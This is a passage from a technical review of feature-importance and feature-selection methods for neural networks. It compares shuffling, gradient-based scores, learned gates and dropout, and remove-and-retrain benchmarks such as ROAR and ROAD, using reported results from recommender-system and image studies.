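In another test, only the first of four inputs was needed, though two of the others were also correlated with the target. The second input's weight was still over a third of the first's. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, and removing any other had almost no effect. The derivative estimate for the first input was only 0.46, but the estimates for the others were near zero, so the first input still ranked highest.

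They also used the estimates to prune inputs, retraining the network after each removal. In a task with seven inputs, either of two pairs was sufficient. The method found one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while removing inputs at random would find one 9.5% of the time.

### Approximate shuffling in recommender models

Modern recommender systems have the same problem on a much larger scale. The model in *SHARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), for the video platform Kuaishou, has 180 features and tens of billions of parameters, most of them in the embeddings. Dropping a feature saves the memory for its embeddings, but shuffling each feature in turn takes a long time with billions of examples.

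SHARK replaces shuffling with a first-order Taylor estimate of its effect on the loss. For each example, it multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature's embedding by the distance from that embedding to the average one. The average of these products over all examples is the feature's score. SHARK then removes the feature with the lowest score, briefly retrains the network and computes new scores. Scoring took one hour, compared with six for a single round of shuffling, and the whole pruning process took one day instead of two.

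Removing features this way cut the model's memory use to 60% of the original, while the AUC for predicting clicks fell only from 0.7283 to 0.7277. Also storing many of the numbers less precisely cut memory use to 30%. In a live test, the smaller model handled 30% more requests per second, and average watch time did not fall.

These results are better than the theory suggests. As shown above, the average first-order term is zero on the training data of a fully trained network, including for trained embeddings. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues compute the scores on test data. A feature that the network has overfitted gets a negative score on test data, because moving its values towards the average would lower the loss, so SHARK removes it early. The models may also never fully converge, because they keep training on new data. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the second-order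 term, but it made little difference.

### Learning how much to shuffle

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ShuffleGate*, build shuffling into the training itself. Each feature has a gate g, a trainable number between 0 and 1:

1. Within each batch of training examples, shuffle every feature separately.
2. For each feature, give the network g times the real embedding plus (1 − g) times the shuffled one.
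3. Train the weights and gates together to minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty proportional to the average gate.
4. Rank the features by their gates, remove the lowest and retrain.

The penalty pushes every gate towards 0, but closing the gate of a useful feature raises the prediction loss. Suppose the network is linear, its weights are frozen and perfect, and the features are independent. A gate of g then raises the squared error by S(1 − g)², where S is the feature's shuffling score. If the penalty on the gate is αg, the total is lowest at

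g = 1 − α/(2S)

or at 0 if S is below α/2. So the gates rank the features exactly as shuffling does, apart from ties at 0, and a gate is above ½ if the shuffling score is above α.

This example also contradicts one of the paper's theorems. According to the theorem, a gate moves all the way to 1 if S is above α and the loss is convex (curves upwards as the gate changes). The example meets both conditions, but the gate settles at 0.75 when S = 2α. The threshold of ½ that Huang and colleagues recommend still works here.

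In practice the weights are not frozen, so the network can rely more on other features as a gate closes. Unlike ordinary shuffling, the gates can therefore reflect how well other features make up for a missing one. In data on film ratings, the film's title had a gate of 0.995, while the film's ID number, which carries much the same information, had a gate near 0. Adding the ID back to the selected features lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.8105 to 0.8099. The time of the rating also had a gate near 0, and adding it back lowered the AUC to 0.7938.

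Huang and colleagues compared rankings on four public datasets by keeping about a quarter of the features and retraining. AutoField, one of the other methods, also trains gates but doesn't shuffle. The table shows the AUC.

| Ranking | Criteo (adverts) | Avazu (adverts) | AliCCP (shopping) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features kept | 0.8014 | 0.7882 | 0.6598 | 0.7950 |
| ShuffleGate | 0.7841 | 0.7723 | 0.6489 | 0.8078 |
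| SHARK | 0.7717 | 0.7723 | 0.6461 | 0.8078 |
| AutoField | 0.7738 | 0.7692 | 0.6485 | 0.8068 |
| Random forest | 0.7626 | 0.7637 | 0.6032 | 0.6946 |

ShuffleGate's only large advantage over SHARK was on Criteo, and it shrank to 0.001 when half the features were kept. The comparison did not include ordinary shuffling, so it can't show whether learned gates give a better ranking or just a faster one.

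On Criteo's 39 features, ShuffleGate took 501 seconds and SHARK took 7,492. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to SHARK scoring the features one at a time. But SHARK's formula scores all of them in one backward pass, so it probably spent most of its time repeatedly removing features and retraining. Huang and colleagues also estimate that SHARK would need about 1,600 years to rank the 270 million individual numbers in the embeddings, which ShuffleGate did in 620 seconds. That estimate assumes SHARK's time would grow in proportion to the number of items, which it wouldn't if SHARK removed many at once.

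The video platform Bilibili has used ShuffleGate to remove over 60% of the features from one of its ranking models. Predictions became over 20% faster, and measures such as the click rate stayed within 0.1% of the original in a six-month test.

Huang and Chu (2025), in *DimGrow*, use the same gates to decide how many numbers each feature's embedding needs. Every feature starts with one number, and the method adds another when all of the feature's current gates are above 0.6. It stops using numbers whose gates fall below 0.01, and drops a feature if none of its gates is above ½ at the end. This avoids training a full-sized model first. With 10% to 50% of the original embedding parameters, the resulting models performed consistently well on three of the same datasets.

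## Experiments that test rankings by retraining

Retraining the network without one feature gives a score for that feature. Retraining it without several top-ranked features at once tests the whole ranking, whichever method produced it. A method can score individual features accurately and still produce a ranking that fails this test, or score them inaccurately and produce one that passes.

### The two tests

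In the fill-in test, researchers overwrite the top k features of a ranking with a constant, usually each feature's average, and measure how much the frozen network's loss rises. In the remove-and-retrain test, they delete these features from the training and test data, or overwrite them in both, and train a new network. A larger rise in loss means a better ranking in either test. Both tests also have a reverse version, in which researchers keep the top k features and remove the rest, so a smaller rise is better. They usually repeat the test for several values of k.

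In the earlier example, y = 1.5x₁ + 1.2x₂ + x₃ + noise with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, the result depends heavily on the version used. Mean replacement ranks the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, and the retraining score ranks them x₃, x₁, x₂. The table shows the rise in loss for each order.

| Test | Order x₁, x₂, x₃ | Order x₃, x₁, x₂ | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in, top 1 overwritten | 2.25 | 1.00 | Mean replacement |
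| Fill-in, top 2 overwritten | 6.93 | 3.25 | Mean replacement |
| Fill-in, only top 1 kept | 2.44 | 6.93 | Mean replacement |
| Fill-in, only top 2 kept | 1.00 | 1.44 | Mean replacement |
| Retrained, top 1 removed | 0.43 | 1.00 | Retraining |
| Retrained, top 2 removed | 6.93 | 1.43 | Mean replacement |
| Retrained, only top 1 kept | 1.27 | 6.93 | Mean replacement |
| Retrained, only top 2 kept | 1.00 | 0.27 | Retraining |

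The mean-replacement order does better in every fill-in row, as expected, because the fill-in test is mean replacement applied to several features at once. With retraining, each method's order does better in two rows. No order could be best in both removal rows, because removing x₃ does the most damage of any single feature, but removing x₁ and x₂ does the most damage of any pair. For keeping features, the best order at both sizes is x₁, x₃, x₂, which neither method produced.

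### A comparison on small networks

Researchers tested rankings by retraining well before deep learning. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods* (2000), compared 16 rankings on seven classification problems. They removed inputs from the bottom of each ranking one by one, trained at least ten networks on each remaining set, and recorded the most accurate set, choosing the smaller one in a tie.

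In their earlier comparison of the same 16 methods, the mean replacement score of Utans and colleagues came first. Five methods based on the sensitivity of the output to each input came between joint fifth and joint tenth. Another method that sets an input to a fixed value came last, so the details of the replacement evidently matter. Although mean replacement came first overall, the five inputs it chose on heart disease data gave an accuracy of 76%, while the five chosen by one of the sensitivity methods gave 83%. None of the 16 methods shuffled the inputs.

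### Learned dropout against mean replacement and shuffling

Chang and colleagues compared mean replacement and shuffling in deep networks. They also included random forests, two penalised linear models (the lasso and the elastic net), Deep Feature Selection, each feature's own association with the target, and their own method, which learns a dropout rate for every input:

1. Train a network and freeze its weights.
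2. Give each feature a probability θ of being present, starting at ½.
3. For each training example, keep each feature with its probability θ and set it to zero otherwise.
4. Adjust the probabilities to minimise the prediction loss plus λ times the number of features kept.
5. Rank the features by their final probabilities.

A choice between keeping and dropping an input has no gradient, so training replaces the choice with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1.

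Their inputs had a mean of zero, so dropping a feature was the same as mean replacement, except that many features were missing at once. In a linear network with independent features, a feature with mean replacement score M adds M(1 − θ) to the expected squared error and λθ to the penalty. Training therefore raises θ if M is above λ and lowers it if M is below λ, so the ranking should roughly follow mean replacement. With correlated features, the two methods can differ. In the three-feature example, restoring x₁ to the frozen network lowers the loss by 2.25 if x₂ is present and by 5.49 if x₂ is missing, and learned dropout accounts for both cases.

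### What the simulations could detect

The two simulations mentioned earlier, one with a sum of features and one with products of pairs, each had 10,000 examples and 40 independent features. The sum always included the most important feature but included the twentieth only 5% of the time. The table gives the rank correlation with the true order.

| Method | Sum, all 40 | Sum, top 5 | Products, all 40 | Products, top 5 |
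|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dropout | 0.933 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Mean replacement | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Shuffling | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.949 |
| Random forest | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.904 | 0.885 |
| Lasso | 0.101 | 0.860 | −0.073 | 0.190 |

These figures are close to the highest that can be expected. The 20 irrelevant features are tied in the true order, so a method that ranks the other 20 perfectly but puts the tied ones in random order would score about 0.936 on average. In the simulation with products, two pairs among the top five are tied, so the correlation there cannot exceed 0.949. The only visible gap between the three network methods is in the top five of the sum, where the scores of 0.92 and 0.82 differ by about one swap, since swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers the correlation by 0.1.

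The simulations therefore show that both simple scores can find relevant features and interactions. They can't show how well the scores work when features are correlated, because every feature was independent of the others.

### Real data and the intensive care network

On four real datasets, Chang and colleagues kept the top-ranked features and either set the rest to zero in the frozen network or retrained without them. The datasets covered deaths among 9,105 hospital patients, 130,065 particle collisions, the popularity of 39,797 news articles and the release years of 515,345 songs.

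In the fill-in test, learned dropout compared well with the other methods on all four datasets. Its lead was clearest on the songs, although it did slightly worse than shuffling there when only the top one or two features remained. After retraining, it matched or beat the others on the first three datasets. Chang and colleagues did not retrain on the songs because it would have taken too long, so the clearest lead comes from the fill-in test alone. That test also suits learned dropout, because the method chooses its probabilities while many features are set to zero in the same frozen network.

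The intensive care data gave a more demanding comparison because the measurements are correlated. The methods compared were learned dropout, mean replacement, a random forest and chance, but not shuffling. Learned dropout did significantly better than mean replacement in both tests, including the one with retraining. This is probably because mean replacement scores each feature with all the others present, while the rankings are tested with only a few features.

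The difference between learned dropout and the random forest was largest with a single feature. Learned dropout ranked the Glasgow Coma Score first and urine output second, while the forest reversed them. The coma score alone gave better predictions than urine output alone.

### Removing pixels from ImageNet

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the remove-and-retrain test to images on a large scale. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

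1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every training and test image separately.
2. Overwrite the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Average their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of 18 rankings on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and on smaller sets of bird and food pictures. The network's accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures was 76.7%. When a random 90% of the pixels were overwritten, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks retrained on pictures altered this way reached 63.5%. About 63 of the 76 percentage points lost without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity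 with such pictures, not from missing information.

The table shows the accuracy after retraining on ImageNet.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge filter, no network | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
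| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than chance. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on their way back through the network, also did worse than chance except when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, generally did no better. Two variants clearly did best: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

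The basic rankings fail partly because they put large negative values last, although a pixel with a large negative gradient affects the output as much as one with a large positive gradient. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, all three basic methods did slightly better than chance. So the experiment does not show that the size of the gradient is useless. Horel and Giesecke avoid this problem by averaging the squared gradient.

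The results also depend on whether one removes the top pixels or keeps them. When networks were trained on only 10% of the pixels, accuracy on ImageNet was 70.4% with the top pixels from integrated gradients, 63.3% with those from SmoothGrad-Squared, and 63.6% with a random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared did best in the removal test but was no better than chance at choosing which pixels to keep. Hooker and colleagues prefer removal because it separates the methods more clearly, but it isn't necessarily the right test for someone who wants a small set of useful inputs.

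### Did the frozen model really not need those features?

To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features.

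This is a fair result for unique information, but the frozen model did rely on the 12 features. All 16 features contain the same source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to cancel that noise in the other four. Overwriting the 12 leaves the noise in place, but a retrained model can cancel it using the four alone. The fill-in test therefore measured reliance reasonably well, and an auditor of that model would need this measurement.

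### The shape of the mask can give away the label

ROAR ranks the pixels of each image separately, so the overwritten area has a different shape in every image. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that this shape can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Overwriting the pixels that a good ranking puts first erases the object, but a retrained network can use the position of the blank area to answer correctly. Its accuracy therefore stays high, which ROAR treats as a sign of a poor ranking.

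They describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask of erased pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last term can offset the second, but it is zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing. This is nearly always the case with a uniform fill colour.

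Rong and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, using only the masks and no pixel values. With some masks, the networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full pictures.

Their remedy is to fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, one solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The fill is much harder to detect, and it changed the results for eight gradient-based methods:

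| Rank correlation between | Uniform fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top pixels first and removing bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Retraining and no retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining and no retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the top pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came last of four related methods with the uniform fill but first with the neighbour fill, ahead of the squared version and VarGrad. So the success of the squared version and VarGrad in ROAR may not carry over to a test with less leakage.

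Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary if the removed pixels are filled in well. Their test without retraining, ROAD, took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, which retrains the network. Their conclusion resembles the earlier finding that conditional replacement can rank features as retraining does. Good replacement values are easier to find for images, where a pixel can be predicted well from its neighbours, than for a table of unrelated measurements.

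The leak can't occur when one ranking covers the whole dataset, because the same features are then missing from every example and the class can't be inferred from the mask. There is no such leak in Chang and colleagues' tests, for example.

### Blurred maps and redundant inputs

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to improve a ROAR result without adding information about what the network does. They blurred the maps of pixel scores before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A different smoothing method had almost the same effect.

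The reason seems to be that blurring groups the removed pixels together. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird picture and retrained networks on the rest. Accuracy was 71% when they removed random scattered pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Removing a rectangle does more damage because it also removes neighbouring pixels, which carry nearly the same information. Similarly, in the three-feature example, removing x₁ does little damage unless x₂ is also removed.

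They also give a small example in which a worse explanation scores better. The label equals the first of two coin flips. Some models rely on the first coin and some on the second, and an accurate method reports which coin each model uses. If a model relied on the second coin, removing that coin leaves the first, which still reveals the label. A method that ignores the model and always reports the first coin scores better in the test, because removing that coin always hides the label.

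One can object that the winning answer is correct about the data, since only the first coin predicts the label. The example shows that ROAR measures information in the data more than it measures the model's reliance on its inputs. Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is not the one that produced the ranking, but argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely used the removed inputs.

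They also acknowledge that redundancy can hide a good ranking, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. They address this by testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop. This works for finding a redundant group, but a comparison at any one level can still favour the wrong method. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurred each map is alongside its ROAR result, and do not advise against using ROAR. A random rectangle would also be a fairer baseline than scattered pixels for methods that remove whole objects.

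### Shuffling and gradients on tables

Varma compared shuffling with averaged gradients on three datasets by retraining networks on only the top or only the bottom 10% of the features. A good ranking should give high accuracy for the top group and low accuracy for the bottom group.

| Data | Shuffling, top | Shuffling, bottom | Gradient, top | Gradient, bottom | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
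| Phone sensors, 561 features | 91.7% | 81.4% | 93.2% | 57.4% | 50.4% |
| Spoken letters, 617 features | 78.7% | 70.0% | 84.1% | 49.8% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 89.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 15.3% | 71.4% |

The top groups were similar, but shuffling was much worse at finding useless features. Varma attributes this to correlated features, which share their importance and so end up in both groups. That doesn't fully explain why the bottom group beat a random choice on two datasets. For the digits, another cause may be the edge pixels that are always black. Shuffling them changes nothing, so they score exactly zero, while pixels that vary can get slightly negative scores by chance and rank below them.

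In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) built a larger comparison from 12 real datasets. They added features that were pure noise, noisy copies of real features, or products of real features. They then used each method to select as many features as the dataset originally had, tuned and trained new networks on the selected features, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

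Their gradient-based method, Deep Lasso, adds a penalty for each feature during training, equal to the square root of the summed squared gradients of the loss with respect to that feature. Deep Lasso then ranks the features by the same quantity. The table shows each method's average place across the datasets, where 1 is best, for ordinary networks and data in which 75% of the features were extras.

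| Extra features | Deep Lasso | XGBoost | Random forest | Own association | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 2.33 | 2.08 | 2.91 | 2.50 | 7.41 |
| Noisy copies | 1.42 | 2.58 | 4.92 | 7.50 | 7.58 |
| Products | 2.17 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 7.25 | 4.92 |

Almost any reasonable method can filter out pure noise. The gradient method had an advantage when the extra features carried some of the same information as the real ones. This advantage was less clear for transformers, a more elaborate type of network. In that case, XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, did slightly better when the extra features were noisy copies of real ones.

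A method's average rank can exaggerate small differences between methods. On particle physics data with noisy copies, accuracy was 81.3% with Deep Lasso and 81.1% with XGBoost, compared with 78.8% without feature selection. The main comparison left out shuffling and mean replacement. Because Deep Lasso changes how the network trains, its success does not show that gradients from an ordinary frozen network would rank features equally well.

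### Recommender systems

Comparisons that include both shuffling and gradients come mostly from research on recommender systems. *ERASE* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 methods on four public datasets. The methods included shuffling, SHARK (the gradient-based estimate described earlier) and SFS, which uses the gradient with respect to a gate on each feature.

With the best number of features for each method, the differences were tiny. For one network on the Criteo advertising data, the AUC was 0.8001 with shuffling, 0.8004 with SHARK and 0.8002 with no selection. The differences were larger with few features. Jia and colleagues summarise the whole curve of AUC against number of features with a measure equal to twice the average AUC minus 1. Converting this measure back gives an average AUC on Criteo of 0.752 for shuffling and 0.769 for SHARK. To stay within 1% of the AUC with all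 39 features, shuffling needed 25 features, while SHARK and SFS needed 15.

Jia and colleagues conclude that shuffling is better at finding redundant features than at finding the few most useful ones, because it scores each feature while all the others are present. That is true of shuffling, but it is also true of the gradient scores, so it doesn't explain why the gradient scores did better. On a company's own data, with 157 features and about 700 million examples, the gap disappeared. Shuffling and SHARK both averaged about 0.909, and each could drop around half of the features without loss.

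*Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) reports the opposite result when only a few features are kept. It compared shuffling with integrated gradients and with feature ablation, which replaces a feature with a fixed baseline value. Retraining on the top 15 to 100 features showed that shuffling had picked the most informative ones. The suggested reason is that shuffling needs no baseline. Mean replacement also needs a baseline, but the result doesn't show how well the average would have worked as one.

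Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared baselines in *FairFS*. Their method averages the gradient of the loss at several points between a feature's embedding and a baseline, much as integrated gradients do. Their baseline was the average of the embeddings of all the features in the same example. On Criteo, it did about as well as zero, the mean or shuffled values when many features remained, and better when few did. They explain that when many features remain, the other features can make up for a bad choice.

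They object to the mean as a baseline because it gave a predicted click rate of 0.293, rather than the 0.5 they consider neutral. But most adverts get no click, so a good predictor with no information would give the overall click rate, not 0.5. Their results support their own baseline better than this argument does, though the baseline's lead over shuffling could be very small. On the Avazu advertising data, one network had an AUC of 0.7932 with their selection and 0.7931 with shuffling, although their selection kept 83% of the features and shuffling kept 96%.

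Like ShuffleGate, *LeAP* (2026) learns how much to shuffle each feature. It performed slightly better than SHARK after retraining on half or a quarter of the features. On a film-ratings dataset, all the leading methods chose the same features, so the dataset could not distinguish between them.

Shuffling noise can also affect such comparisons. *FORTE* (2026) describes a production system that uses shuffling to retire features. Using ten times as many examples reduced the typical standard deviation between shuffles by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the √10 ≈ 3.2 expected from theory. For a similar number of forward passes, using more examples and fewer shuffles gave rankings closer to a reference ranking computed on 1.5 million examples. Because the reference also came from shuffling, this shows that the ranking is stable but doesn't test whether it picks the right features.

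### What each experiment can and cannot show

| Experiment | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa | Mean replacement chose inputs well for small networks | How shuffling compares, or whether the result holds for deep networks |
| Chang and colleagues, simulations | Both simple scores find relevant, independent features | The effect of correlation |
| Chang and colleagues, intensive care | Learned dropout chose better small sets than mean replacement | How shuffling compares on the same data |
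| Hooker and colleagues | Filling in pixels without retraining can greatly overstate lost information | Which gradient method best describes the original network |
| Rong and colleagues | Mask shape and fill method can reverse a ranking of methods | Whether neighbour filling would work for tables |
| Song and colleagues | A better ROAR result need not mean a better explanation | Which of the original methods was right |
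| Varma | Shuffling can leave useful features at the bottom | Whether correlation or the handling of zero scores was to blame |
| Cherepanova and colleagues | Training with a gradient penalty helps when extra features are redundant | How shuffling or ordinary gradients would do |
| Jia and colleagues | Gradient scores beat shuffling with few features on public advertising data | Why the gap disappeared on company data |
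| *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* | Shuffling can beat integrated gradients and a fixed baseline | Whether this holds beyond one company's data |
| Wang and colleagues | The baseline matters most when few features remain | Whether a neutral prediction should be 0.5 |
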